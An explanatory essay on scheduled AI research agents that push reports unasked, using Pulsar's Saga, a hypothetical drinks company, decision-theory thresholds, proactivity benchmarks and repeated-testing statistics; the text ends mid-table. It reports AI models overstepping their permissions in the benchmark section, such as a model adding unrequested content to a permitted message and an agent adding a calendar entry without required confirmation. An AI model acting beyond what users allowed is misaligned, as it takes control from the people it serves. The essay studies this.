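# AI Agents That Research on a Schedule and Deliver Reports Unasked: Risks, Oversight and Responsibility

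## What a scheduled research agent is and how it works

A scheduled research agent is an AI system that gathers data, analyses it and sends reports repeatedly after a person has briefed it once. Companies sell such systems mainly for repeated work, such as tracking competitors, following what people post about a brand or keeping a summary of medical evidence current. "Agent" here means a program built around a language model that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. For example, it can run a search, do a calculation on the results, search again and then draft a text.

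A good example is Saga, made by the London company Pulsar, which sells software that marketing and communications teams use to analyse social media and news. When Pulsar (2026) launched Saga on 10 June as a private beta, a trial for selected customers, it described an agent that runs continuously on a team's data and sends the team finished research. The data sit in a data lake, a large store of raw records, that goes back fifteen years. According to Pulsar's *Introducing Saga, the research agent that never clocks out* (2026), the trial had a few dozen users, and Saga can send them a briefing every Monday morning, cover four markets from one brief, and warn of an emerging problem. In "crisis mode" it sends hourly updates to the team's chat channel, with draft statements for the press. On 21 October Pulsar (2026) announced that the agent had entered public beta as STORY, a name its staff had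 already used during the private beta.

Pulsar's claim that Saga is the first autonomous research agent for social intelligence holds only if "social intelligence" is read narrowly. A year before Saga, Market Logic, which sells market research software, announced "always-on" agents that monitor and analyse market data. Pulsar (2025) had itself launched a family of agents in October 2025, including "Sentinels" for alerts and "Analysts" for research reports. Saga combines alerts and research reports in one product and adds a standing brief.

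### A brief for a drinks company

Imagine a company that sells soft drinks in Britain, Germany, Poland and Spain. Nobody on its small communications team has time to read what people write about its drinks in four countries. The head of communications buys access to an agent like Saga and writes a brief, the standing instruction that tells the agent what to watch, how to analyse it and what to deliver:

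- Watch social media posts, news and broadcasts that mention our twelve drinks or our three main rivals in the four countries.
- Score our reputation in each country by the same method, and compare the scores with last week's.
- Have a report in my inbox, and in the four country managers' inboxes, by seven every Monday.
- On any day, warn us at once if complaints about one drink in one country reach 200 in 24 hours and are also at least three times their daily average over the past four weeks. After a warning, update us every hour and draft a statement for the press.

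The fourth instruction contains a reporting threshold, the rule the agent uses to decide whether a finding is worth sending. The agent sends a warning when a drink has drawn at least 200 complaints in the past 24 hours and that number is at least three times its four-week daily average. The minimum of 200 prevents a warning when complaints about a minor drink rise from two to eight, and the comparison with the average prevents repeated warnings about a drink that draws 250 complaints every day.

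Pulsar lets the client set the threshold, and gives the example of Saga catching a cluster of posts "at 200 mentions, not 20,000". But Pulsar also offers to escalate "a tone shift", or a group of people that no existing category covers. Neither is a simple count, so a client who asks for them leaves part of the rule to the model's judgement and cannot predict exactly what will trigger a warning.

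The agent also needs a trigger to start work. This can be a scheduled time, as with the Monday report, or an outside event, such as a simple counter registering the two-hundredth complaint. The agent can also check for useful work itself. In that case, the software launches it at short intervals, and it goes through the new data and stops if it finds nothing to do. The drinks company's warning could run on a counter or on regular checks, and the head of communications would hardly notice the difference. Pulsar doesn't specify in its launch post which trigger Saga uses, but it promises that a client will know "inside the hour" if an influencer it has signed gets into trouble, which implies checks at least that frequent.

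### One run, step by step

A run is one cycle of the agent's work, which starts with a trigger and ends with a report or without one. Pulsar publishes much about Saga's jobs but little about how it works internally. Makers of simpler agents do document how theirs work. Jitterbit sells software for connecting business systems, and its *competitor intel agent* starts on a daily or weekly schedule. It builds a search prompt from the topics the client has configured, searches the web, condenses the results into a short briefing and emails it to a fixed list of people. Nous Research's *Tutorial* for its Hermes agent sets up a morning news briefing with one typed command, made up of a timing code, "0 8 * * *" (eight o'clock every day), and a paragraph of instructions. Saga's runs are presumably more elaborate, but they have to go through the same stages. A Monday run for the drinks company goes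 something like this.

At five in the morning the scheduled trigger fires, and the software loads the brief and the notes that the agent saved after earlier runs. A language model retains nothing from one run to the next by itself, so the software has to put the brief into the model's input every week, even though the client wrote it only once. The agent can also use last week's scores and the stories already reported if the notes record them. If nobody has noted that the Spanish manager settled a complaint on Friday, the agent may well present it as news on Monday.

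Next the agent collects data. It might query the vendor's store, as Saga does, or search the open web, as Jitterbit's agent does. Larger jobs can be split among several copies of the agent. In the Hermes tutorial, the main agent gives three topics to three sub-agents, which search in parallel, and then merges what they return. The agent can analyze only what its queries return. If a query contains only the drink's official name, a Polish post that uses a nickname for it never reaches the analysis.

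Pulsar names two techniques for the analysis, embeddings and clustering. An embedding turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Clustering then groups the lists that are close together. Nobody has to define the groups beforehand, so a run can find a theme that no one thought to look for, such as forty Polish posts about an odd aftertaste that share no keyword. A person or model still has to look at the group and name it. The agent also counts posts, classifies them as friendly or hostile, and calculates the reputation scores.

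The agent then compares the results with last time's, which gives a recurring report most of its value. Germany's score has gone from 74 to 73 and Poland's from 71 to 65, and an aftertaste cluster has appeared since last week. Simple designs use a time window instead of stored results. Jitterbit's agent filters for industry stories from the past 24 to 48 hours, so "new" means "recently published". An old story would count as new if a second newspaper picked it up on Wednesday.

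Next, the agent decides whether to report. On Mondays the brief requires a report even in a dull week, so the agent decides only what to put at the top. On other days it reports only if the results meet the threshold, and most runs end without a report. When a report is needed, the model drafts it from the figures and the posts, ideally with links back to them, and the software sends it. Unlike a question-answering tool, the agent delivers its results without being asked, which is called push delivery. Pulsar's *The autonomous research agent for social and media intelligence* gives the inbox and the chat service Slack as destinations. Finally, the software stores the report, the scores and the new notes, and the next run starts from those.

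Suppose that on the Thursday of that week an hourly check finds 240 complaints in Poland about a new elderflower drink, against a daily average of 30. Many allege that the drink has made people ill. The count is above 200 and eight times the average, so both conditions are met. At 14:10, without having asked anything that day, the head of communications and the Polish manager receive a draft statement and a warning that the story is spreading and will probably reach the national press by the weekend.

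### Three other designs

Elicit, a company whose software searches and summarises scientific papers, added recurring work to its research agent on 30 September 2026. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) gives a sample brief: every Monday, find new evidence on CAR-T therapies (treatments that re-engineer a patient's immune cells), update the team's summary with findings that change the current picture, and report what changed, with links. The user describes the task in ordinary words, and the agent proposes detailed instructions and a daily or weekly schedule. The user can edit both before switching the routine on, and can pause it later. The drinks company's head of communications, by contrast, wrote her brief from scratch.

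This kind of routine also maintains a document. In Annamalai's description, the agent finds evidence, assesses it, updates the document and then gives the user a summary to review. Because the update comes before the review, colleagues who rely on the document may open the new version before anyone has checked it.

Valona Intelligence, a Finnish company, sells competitive intelligence, which is research on rivals and industries for corporate strategy teams. Valona (2026) announced its Deep Research Agent on 24 November. According to Business Quarter's *Valona automates recurring competitive intelligence research* (2026), the agent prepares and updates analyses before the strategy team requests them, covering competitors' investments, their financial performance and the state of the industry, with links to sources. Saga both does its work and delivers it unasked, but Valona's design separates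 the two steps, so an analysis can wait until somebody wants it. A wrong analysis that nobody opens does no harm. The 70% in Valona's slogan, *Start every research request 70% complete*, is a marketing figure, and measuring it would require defining a complete answer to a question no client has asked yet.

OpenAI brought the idea to consumers with ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025, at first for subscribers to its most expensive plan. Pulse did research overnight and showed the results in the morning as cards in the ChatGPT app. Users could tell it what they wanted to see, but they did not have to write a brief. It inferred their likely interests from past chats and feedback and, with permission, from their email and calendar. This makes Pulse a borderline case. It runs on a schedule and delivers results unasked, but much of the brief is inferred, and the user has no written instruction to check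 the results against.

These products also differ in intervention depth, which is how far the agent goes alone. It may prepare material, suggest something for a person to review, or act without confirmation. Valona's agent prepares material. Saga makes suggestions when it attaches a draft statement and a recommended line to take, but it leaves publication to the client. Some of Pulsar's 2025 agents could go further. The company described Sentinels that turn an anomaly into an internal incident ticket or a blocking action. Pulsar's founder, Francesco D'Orazio, said at the time that AI's power lay in informing decisions, "not in acting independently without full context". Eight months later he presented Saga as Pulsar's first product that "ships the story itself", and added that the story had always been the analyst's job. These statements are compatible if "acting" means only publishing, blocking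 or buying, but harder to reconcile if it includes deciding what the data mean and whom to tell. The agent has already done a good part of that deciding by the time the Polish manager sees the warning on her screen at 14:10.

### Alerts, dashboards and chat assistants

Communications teams had monitoring tools long before they had agents. The two overlap, but they differ most clearly in who interprets the data and when.

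| Tool | What starts the work | What the user receives | Who interprets the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | A match with a fixed rule | A notice that something happened | The user, afterwards |
| Dashboard | The clock or a data feed refreshes it | Current values of measures someone chose earlier | The user, while looking |
| Chat assistant | The user's question | An answer | The assistant, on the point the user raised |
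| Scheduled research agent | A trigger | A finished report, or nothing | The agent, before the user sees anything |

A plain alert can use the same threshold as a scheduled agent. The drinks company could set one at 200 complaints and get a message at the same minute on Thursday, but the message would contain only a number and a link, and someone would have to read the posts to learn that they were about illness. Annamalai makes the same distinction at Elicit, where the older Alerts told users that new papers existed and Routines go on to investigate what the papers change. When Pulsar (2026) launched Crisis Oracle, a crisis-warning system, in February, it made a different complaint about the older tools, arguing that keyword alerts and sentiment dashboards raise issues too late or produce too much noise. A scheduled agent faces the same trade-off because it also needs a threshold, which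 can be set too high or too low.

Vendors especially like to contrast scheduled agents with chat. Brief, a software company, tells customers that in a chat the user starts the conversation, while each of its agents has "a job, a schedule, and a place it delivers results". Pulsar, more bluntly, says that its competitors' "copilots", the chat windows they attach to dashboards, forget everything once the user closes the tab. It suggests giving a copilot and its own agent, Saga, the same task, leaving both alone for thirty days, and seeing which has produced anything. Saga would win because it runs on a timer and the copilot does not, but the test doesn't measure whether its reports are any good.

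A scheduled agent differs from a conversational assistant in having a timer, a stored instruction and an address for the results, not in its underlying model. Hermes, for example, is an assistant that people can talk to, and the command in the Nous Research tutorial turns the same assistant into a scheduled agent.

### Saga at the World Cup

Launch posts are good evidence of what a vendor offers, but not of how well it works. Pulsar's June announcements contain no error rate and no comparison of Saga's reports with a human analyst's on the same data. The public accounts of Saga at work are not an independent evaluation, since they come from Pulsar itself, which used the agent during the 2026 football World Cup. They are still informative because two of them conflict on how much a person had to do.

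The product was a daily briefing on brands at the tournament. Pulsar's *The World Cup Intelligence Dispatch* (2026) drew on posts from 20 markets and ranked brands by a "reputational health score" from 0 to 100. The score combines five weighted measures: how positively people speak of the brand, how prominent it is in the conversations that mention it, how much of its coverage comes from leading news outlets, its share of all the talk about brands, and how steady the volume of talk is. Someone has to choose the weights, and different weights could change the ranking even if the posts stayed the same. Because the score combines several measures, the drinks company's fall from 71 to 65 in Poland may come from angrier customers or just from a burst of posts that made the volume less steady.

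Pulsar's *We set our autonomous research agent on the World Cup* (2026), written on 22 June during the tournament, says that the company gave its agent, Saga, a brief "and left Saga to it". The researcher who did the work gives a different account in Pulsar's *How I used a research agent*, describing a Boolean query, which joins keywords with AND, OR and NOT, that the researcher built by hand and expanded throughout the tournament as new campaigns, hashtags and unexpected brands appeared. The query eventually collected about four million posts, articles and broadcast items. The researcher counts these revisions among the most important parts of the project. The agent implemented much of the analysis, including the health score, while the researcher chose which questions to ask and which odd movements to pursue.

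The researcher's version is more believable because it is more detailed and less flattering to the sales pitch. Further down, even the June post describes Pulsar as "continually tweaking" the briefing. A World Cup is an extreme case, with new sponsors and jokes every day. Soft drinks in four countries change more slowly, but they do change. If the drinks company writes its brief in March, lists twelve drinks by name and launches a thirteenth in May, the Monday reports will still arrive by seven and look complete, but they will omit the new drink until a person adds its name.

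## What changes when no one has asked

A message can be "unrequested" in three senses: nobody chose the moment, nobody named the topic, or nobody approved the action. It can be unrequested in one of these senses and not in the others. When the warning about the elderflower drink arrives on Thursday, the head of communications has not asked for anything that day, but she did ask for warnings of this kind when she wrote the brief.

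### Three senses of "unrequested"

She chose seven o'clock for the Monday report herself. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that offer help unasked, and it excludes timers that a user has set in advance. Such a timer goes off without a request on the day, but the agent has nothing to decide. By that test, the timing of the Thursday warning isn't proactive either. Although no person picked 14:10, two numbers in the brief determined it. A warning about a shift in tone would be different, since the agent would have to decide when one was due.

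The agent also chose what to report on. The brief names twelve drinks but mentions neither illness nor an odd aftertaste, and the agent reported both. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) treats deciding what to look for as a separate problem from deciding when to act, since finishing a task often takes information that the user never mentioned. It reports that agents trained to look for such information learned what to ask more readily than when to stop, and that they did not yet use the extra evidence in their final answers. A week's posts always contain some themes, few of which matter, so a client should expect similar problems from a scheduled agent that looks for themes nobody has named.

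The brief covers drafting a press statement but not publishing it. It is less clear whether the brief covers the forecast that the story will reach the national press by the weekend. Nobody asked for forecasts, though "warn us" arguably covers one, and a forecast may well lead the Polish manager to start phoning retailers. A brief is a loose version of the separate permission record that Tang and colleagues propose, which lists what the agent may do, to what, for which purpose and until when. The agent may guess that the client would allow more, but only actual consent changes the record.

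Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, divide the same ground into five design dimensions:

- task scope: whether the help belongs to what the user is doing now or to some other task;
- anticipation horizon: whether the user needs the result now, later in the same working session, or after it;
- activation trigger: whether a user's request, an outside event or the agent's own review starts the search for useful work;
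- processing timing: whether the agent works while the user is working or while the user is away;
- intervention depth: whether it prepares, suggests or executes.

Three of these (horizon, trigger and processing timing) concern timing. Separating them is useful because an agent can do the work at one time and deliver it at another. The drinks company's agent could analyse a cluster of aftertaste complaints at 14:10 and hold the result until the head of communications is out of her meeting, but holding it would be a mistake if the complaints were about illness.

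### A brief that has gone stale

Suppose in June the company sells its iced tea, one of the twelve drinks in the brief, to one of its three rivals. The lawyers, accountants and sales team hear about it, but nobody tells the agent. In July the new owner changes the recipe, and 300 Spanish customers complain in a day, against a daily average of 40. This meets both conditions of the reporting threshold. The agent warns the company, updates it every hour, and drafts a statement apologising for the drink, which the company no longer makes.

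No one at the company wants this warning, although the client requested every part of it in the brief. The client set the rule that determined when it was sent, named the iced tea and approved the draft. The three tests therefore need to be applied to what the client would ask for today, and the brief is evidence of that only while someone keeps it up to date. Someone asking a chat assistant a question that day would not have this problem, because she would know about the sale and wouldn't ask about the iced tea.

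The mistaken warning is easy to spot, but the same complaints are harder to notice in the Monday report, where they lower Spain's reputation score. Unless the report breaks the score down by drink, the Spanish manager cannot tell that her score fell because of a rival's recipe.

An expiry date on each line of the brief would help, and the permission record that Tang and colleagues describe includes one. Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, ask more broadly for ways to update and forget what an agent has stored, and to let users inspect it. The agent could also catch the problem itself, since it collects news about the company's drinks and the sale was probably in the news. A good agent would ask whether to keep watching the iced tea. Nobody requested that question, but it would be more useful than most of the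 reports. Oh and colleagues include a related test in their simulations, with some cases where the right response is to do nothing because the opportunity to help has passed or someone has already dealt with the matter.

### Four things a question does

Stale briefs are one instance of a more general argument that push delivery is riskier than answering questions. It starts from four things that a question does:

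- It fixes the scope. "Why are people in Poland complaining about the elderflower drink?" names a country, a product and a problem.
- It carries current context. Whoever asks on Thursday knows what has happened up to Thursday.
- It guarantees a reader who can follow up. The person who asked is waiting for the answer, and if it looks odd she can ask how many of the posts came from one account.
- It limits the number of outputs. People ask only as many questions as they have time for, whereas the drinks company's agent delivers 260 copies of the Monday report a year (52 reports to five inboxes) before it has sent a single warning.

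A standing brief weakens all four. If they keep errors rare and help people notice them, delivering reports unasked should let more errors through.

The claim about scope is the easiest to dispute, because real questions specify much less than the Polish example suggests. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants on long projects, has 100 tasks with simulated users whose opening requests leave 524 requirements unstated, an average of more than five per task. A brief can be written with far more care. The head of communications can spend an afternoon on it, show it to the four country managers and test it on last year's posts, which hardly anyone would do for a question they mean to ask once. Her reporting threshold is more exact than most of what people type into a chat window. But she can't avoid repeating any omission that remains. If the query lacks the Polish nickname for a drink,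 someone who asks once gets one incomplete answer, but the agent sends an incomplete report every Monday. Because the reports all have the same gap, they agree with one another, which makes them look reliable.

A standing brief also has a real advantage, because a fixed method makes reports comparable. Poland's fall from 71 to 65 means something only if the agent calculated both scores in the same way, and a person who asked a fresh question each Monday would word it a little differently each time. But removing the iced tea to keep the brief current means that new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. If someone notices that the brief needs updating, the company can have the agent calculate one week's scores both ways and mark where the method changed.

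Stored notes make up for some of the missing context. When *π-Bench* removed the earlier sessions on which a task depended, the share of unstated requirements that agents handled without being told fell by 9.5 percentage points on average. The quality of the finished work fell by only 2.5 points, apparently because the simulated user eventually supplied whatever the agent had missed. One model, Kimi K2.5, handled 43.1% of the unstated requirements unprompted but still met 61.6% of the criteria for the finished work.

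That result supports the claim about the reader. Much of what looks like competence in a chat assistant comes from the user correcting it along the way. At five on Monday morning there is no user, so whatever the agent fails to work out presumably goes uncorrected into the report. The recipients can still write back after seven, but by then five people have the report, and some will have read only the first paragraph.

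### Work done while the user is away

People may prefer an agent that works in their absence, even if they have to correct the result. Oh and colleagues asked 30 people to read scenarios and imagine themselves as the user. In three of the scenarios, the agent could help at once, but only by using resources that the user's current task needed. In one, for example, the extra work would have used up the AI allowance that the user needed to finish a job application before its deadline. Participants accepted correct help of this kind in 26.7% of cases, compared with 97.8% for help that was prepared in idle time but needed correction the next morning.

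The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 97.8% comes from asking participants whether they would use a flawed draft rather than make the material themselves. The closer comparison is between the same help given immediately and in idle hours. Acceptance was 67.7 points higher for idle hours, at about 94%. The low acceptance of immediate help is also due in large part to the set-up, since few people would let an assistant use up the allowance they need for a deadline. A third result is more useful for judging push delivery. When immediate help threatened neither the deadline nor the resources, and required only ten minutes of review, 64.4% still preferred to have it done in idle time. One of the others explained that an agent working overnight can't be corrected midway if it goes in the wrong direction.

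This is a small study of stated preferences. Twenty-four of the 30 participants were students, all of them used language models at least four days a week, and none faced the consequences of their choices. They also knew that the overnight draft contained errors, whereas the head of communications doesn't know whether Monday's report does, and finding out is a large part of the work. The study therefore gives some support to running the agent at night and delivering in the morning. It doesn't show that reports made this way are safer, because people can reasonably prefer a riskier option.

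### When a report is worth sending

When people have to ask for reports, their limited time keeps the number down. An agent that sends reports unasked needs a rule to limit them. Kaur and colleagues suggest an "interruption budget", a cap on how often an agent may disturb someone, but a cap doesn't determine which reports are worth sending.

Long before there were language-model agents, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out a rule for when software should act without being asked. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an add-on to the email program Outlook. LookOut analysed each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to make an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it opened the calendar with the details filled in, asked whether to do so, or did nothing.

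Let $p$ be the probability that the user has the goal $G$, given the evidence. The system can act ($A$) or not act ($\neg A$), and $u$ is the value of each of the four possible outcomes. The expected utilities are

$$eu(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$eu(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

The system should act when the first is larger than the second. Setting them equal and solving for $p$ gives the threshold

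$$p^* = \frac{w}{w+g}$$

where $g = u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)$ is what acting gains if the user has the goal, and $w = u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)$ is what acting wastes if the user doesn't.

If a useful report saves its reader a net 50 minutes and a useless one wastes 10, then $p^*$ is 10/(10 + 50), so the agent should send the report if the chance that it is useful is at least 1/6. This low threshold explains why a vendor can honestly believe that more reports are better. But the reader may act on a useful-looking report that contains a mistake. If this risk wastes an expected 30 minutes, the gain shrinks to 20 minutes and the threshold rises to 10/(10 + 20), or 1/3.

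Even that assumes she recognises a useless report and drops it after ten minutes. If she acts on the useless ones too, with the same expected loss of time, each one loses her 40 minutes and the threshold is 40/(40 + 20), or 2/3. The right threshold therefore depends heavily on how well the reader can tell useful reports from useless ones, which the agent doesn't control and probably can't observe.

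The benefit also depends on who is on the mailing list. A report that saves the Polish manager 50 minutes and wastes 10 minutes for each of the other four recipients saves the company only 10 minutes overall. If early notice of an illness story would save ten hours of repair work and an unhelpful warning would waste ten minutes, the Thursday warning is worth sending whenever its chance of helping is above 1 in 61, leaving aside any harm from acting on a mistake. In Horvitz's account, the threshold rises when the user is deep in another task and falls when the user is rushed and would badly miss the help.

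He also gave the system the option of asking first. Suppose a one-line message ("Complaints about the elderflower drink are rising. Do you want a report?") takes the reader two minutes, whatever she answers. With the original figures of 50 and 10 minutes, asking is better than staying silent once the chance that the report is useful passes 4%, and sending the report unasked is better than asking only above 80%. Between those two figures, the agent should ask. But this works only if somebody is there to answer, and a question sent at five in the morning delays the report until seven or later.

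Another of Horvitz's principles is to do less when the evidence is weak. When LookOut couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. The drinks company's agent could likewise report that complaints are at eight times their average and leave out the forecast about the weekend.

Tang and colleagues amend the rule in two ways that suit a scheduled agent. First, they count the chance to look again later as part of the value of staying silent. An agent that checks every hour loses only an hour by waiting, so waiting is often reasonable at 180 complaints. Second, they rule out any action the agent doesn't have permission to take, whereas a pure cost-benefit formula could justify publishing the press statement without consent if the gain were large enough.

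### Silence, asking and acting

Someone has to estimate the probability in the formula, and current models aren't very good at the resulting choice of whether to act and how far to go. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 people judge 8,000 responses by ten models in simulated email, calendar and payment apps. At each point the model could do nothing, draw the user's attention to something, prepare something or carry it out. The judges accepted 72.88% of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the 3,575 responses they rejected across all ten models, 61.2% came too early or went too far.

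The two best models did nothing in about 30% of cases, while seven of the other eight did nothing in 5% or fewer. Restraint doesn't guarantee good judgement, since the remaining model, the small Qwen 3.5 9B, did nothing in 21% of cases and came second to last. Restraint doesn't save work either, as Gemini 3.8 Flash issued slightly more commands on average before a silence that the judges accepted than before an accepted intervention. A scheduled run that ends without a report can likewise involve a full analysis, and a client who measures the agent by its output will undervalue such runs. However, Pei and colleagues judged each moment separately, so their figures don't capture how repeated needless messages affect a reader.

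Models can exceed their permissions even after looking them up. In one scenario, a stored rule allowed the agent to send a family member a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8 27B sent just those two words. Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the same rule but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the judges rejected the message as excessive. An agent that sends country managers a warning with an unrequested forecast attached is making a milder form of the same mistake.

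It is harder to assess whether an agent asks the right questions. Tang and colleagues point out that an answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does next. By that standard, the agent should ask whether the company still owns the iced tea, but not whether to send a warning that the brief already demands. *π-Bench* gives an agent equal credit for working out an unstated requirement and for asking about it, and the nine models it covers scored between 43.1% and 67.0%. They did worst on tasks where a document can look finished before the job is done. In legal handovers, they met 84.1% of the criteria for the finished work but handled only 38.1% of the unstated requirements, leaving the user to bring up missing papers and next steps. Unnecessary questions don't lower the score, so it can't show whether an agent asks too many.

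Older results are little help in judging whether an agent stays silent when it should. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best models scored 40% on 1,000 invented office cases. Those models are now well out of date, and every case contained a problem to solve, so staying silent was never the right choice.

Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory. They ran nine models through ten simulated scenarios, each lasting seven to ten days, in which users differed in how much they wanted to approve. Even the strongest model, Claude Opus 5, went exactly as far as the user wanted in only 52.4% of tasks, and the others did so in 39% to 51%. When two jobs competed, the combinations on average picked the urgent one 44% of the time and explicitly postponed the other 11%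 of the time, though an agent that postponed a job without saying so got no credit.

These agents seem to have the opposite fault to the ones in HALO, but an agent can have both. When the simulated user had delegated a job completely, they made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77% of cases. An agent can raise a matter too early and then wait for permission it already has. The main runs had the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on for GPT-5.6 Sol improved its work but hardly changed how often it stopped at the right depth.

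Users notice such mismatches. In the 30-person study, participants also read four week-long logs and rated their trust in the agent on a five-point scale on days 2, 4 and 7. The agent's work was always correct, and the logs varied only in whether it took as much initiative as the user had asked for. In one log the user asked to confirm every study session before it went into the calendar, and on day 4 the agent added one without asking. Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when a misjudged intervention followed a well-judged one, and rose by 1.27 points when the order was reversed. When an agent behaved well, slipped once and behaved well again, trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, although participants rated the last action as entirely fitting. The language models that scored trust in the simulations penalized such lapses much less, so a vendor that tests its agent only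 with such models could miss what its customers mind most.

People were more tolerant of too much asking than of too little. When the user had demanded prior approval, 68.3% of choices went to an agent that asked first but left something out, over one that did complete work without asking. When the user had delegated the job, 85% went to an agent that asked needlessly but did complete work, over one that acted without asking but left something out. This suggests that a new scheduled agent should start by suggesting and go further only when the client says so, but the evidence is thin. The survey reminded participants of their earlier ratings, which may have exaggerated the shifts in their answers, and they read about the "week" in less than an hour. None of the 13 benchmarks and studies of proactive agents that Tang and colleagues tabulated followed the same people over the long term, so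 they don't show whether clients who stop trusting a regular report start reading it again months later.

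## False alarms, missed events and repeated testing

An agent that looks for themes nobody named in the brief runs many tests a day, and each one can raise a false alarm. Suppose the drinks company's agent sorts each day's posts into 200 clusters and tests every cluster for an unusual rise. If each test has a 1% chance of signalling a rise when nothing has changed, the company should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms on a day when no cluster has changed. If the clusters are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%.

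Now suppose a real crisis comes once in 100 days and the test catches it 90% of the time. With $m$ clusters, an error rate $\alpha$, a daily chance $\pi$ of a crisis and a chance $s$ of catching it, the share of alarms that are real is about

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + m\alpha} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 200 \times 0.01} \approx 0.45\%$$

Fewer than 1 alarm in 200 is real. The test is as accurate as promised, but 100 days contain 20,000 chances for a false alarm and only one for a real one. An early illness warning needs a 1 in 61 chance of helping to be worth sending, and these alarms fall well short of that.

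The average stays at 2 false alarms a day even if many clusters move together, as they might over a public holiday, but the alarms then come in bunches with more quiet days in between. The 1% error rate is more doubtful, because people copy one another. If people complained independently, at an average of 30 complaints a day, 50 or more would arrive by chance on fewer than one day in a thousand, but a single shared joke can produce 50 in an afternoon. A textbook formula will therefore probably give too low an error rate, so someone has to measure the rate by running the test on months of old posts.

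The reporting threshold in the brief has the same problem. It has a false-alarm rate even though it isn't a statistical test, and the agent applies it to 48 combinations of drink and country. The Monday report has the problem on a smaller scale. Comparing four countries' scores with the previous week's makes 208 comparisons a year. At a 5% error rate, about ten of them will look like real movements even if no country's reputation changes.

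### Looking again at the same data

The 200 clusters are different questions asked on the same day, but an agent can also go wrong by asking one question repeatedly as data accumulate. Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials, where doctors want to look at the results before a trial ends. In *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data*, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) set out to calculate how likely a significant result becomes within the first 50 tests. A result is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in no more than 5% of trials.

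*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good treatments when accumulating data are tested repeatedly. With one test, the chance is 5%, as intended. The chance of at least one significant result rises to 14% with five tests, 19% with ten, 25% with twenty and 32% with fifty, and it approaches certainty if testing never stops. With separate tests on unrelated data, the chance would be higher, at 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty. It rises more slowly with accumulating data because each test includes all the data from the earlier ones.

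Pocock's correction uses a stricter significance threshold at every look, such as 1.58% for five looks or 1.06% for ten. He illustrates it with a trial that compared two drug combinations for lymphoma and had five looks. At the third look the response rates were almost equal, at 18 of 40 patients and 17 of 36. By the fifth they were 23 of 67 and 31 of 59. The difference was significant at 5% but not at 1.58%, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive". The correction works only if the investigators decide in advance how many times they will look.

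The drinks company's agent checks again every hour after a warning. Suppose each update on the elderflower drink tests whether opinion has shifted for or against the company since 14:10 on Thursday. By 10:10 on Friday there have been 20 updates, and if the conditions resemble Pocock's, there is a 25% chance that at least one has reported a shift that did not happen.

### Evidence summaries that update every week

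A living systematic review is a regularly updated summary of evidence, such as the CAR-T one in Annamalai's sample brief for Elicit. These reviews often include a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, and each update repeats that calculation with more data.

The chance of a false finding within a year of weekly looks is probably lower than the 32% that Pocock's figures give for fifty looks. Repeating a calculation on unchanged data gives the same answer and adds no risk, so the number of new studies matters more than the number of looks. Pocock's figures also assume that each look adds the same amount of data to a trial that started with none. Adding two trials to a summary that already pools thirty changes the result much less. The risk is greatest for new treatments with few studies, which are also the treatments people most want weekly updates on.

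Simmonds, Salanti and colleagues (2017) argue in *Living Systematic Reviews* that whether a review needs correction for repeated testing depends on its purpose. If it only presents the best current evidence, standard methods may be enough, provided that reviewers know the results may change. If people base decisions on it, more caution may be needed, because the chance of a false positive rises rapidly with the number of updates.

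Practice is divided in much the same way. The protocol for *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, a living review begun in April 2020, planned weekly searches and Trial Sequential Analysis, a method that adjusts the threshold for repeated testing. *Interventions for myopia control in children* rules out formal sequential methods and republishes only when new evidence changes a finding or the confidence in it. In 2017, an expert panel of Cochrane, the main organisation for medical reviews, advised against using Trial Sequential Analysis in Cochrane reviews. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, report that the opposition has since softened slightly, and they would like the method to be used more widely. Both helped develop it, but they concede that most of the more than 10,000 reviews that use it lack a proper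 advance plan or contain other mistakes.

Readers who see an update only when an estimate has moved will get an exaggerated idea of how much the evidence is changing. Estimates drift up and down as studies come in, so these updates will tend to appear when chance has moved the estimate furthest. Elicit's sample brief has the same problem because it calls only for findings that change the picture. Showing the current estimate and its margin of error every time would avoid this, but many of the updates would be dull.

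Earlier results can also influence which data arrive later. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* deals with cases where researchers decide whether to run another study after seeing the pooled result so far. Something similar happens when the drinks company publishes a statement about the elderflower drink. People will reply, the agent will count the replies, and the next hourly update may report that the story is growing.

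### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to reduce false alarms from 200 daily tests is a stricter threshold. Dividing the 1% by 200 gives each cluster an error rate of 0.005% and cuts the expected number of false alarms over 100 days from 200 to one. The stricter threshold also misses more real events. If the test's measurements follow a normal curve, a crisis strong enough to trigger the original test 90% of the time will trigger the stricter one only 39% of the time. If the crisis continues at the same strength, it has a 63% chance of triggering the stricter test by the end of the second day.

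Another remedy is to confirm the result on fresh data. The agent waits for the next day's posts and raises the alarm only if the same cluster passes the 1% test again.

| Rule | False alarms in 100 days | Chance of catching the crisis | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% test on each cluster | 200 | 90% on the first day | 0.4% |
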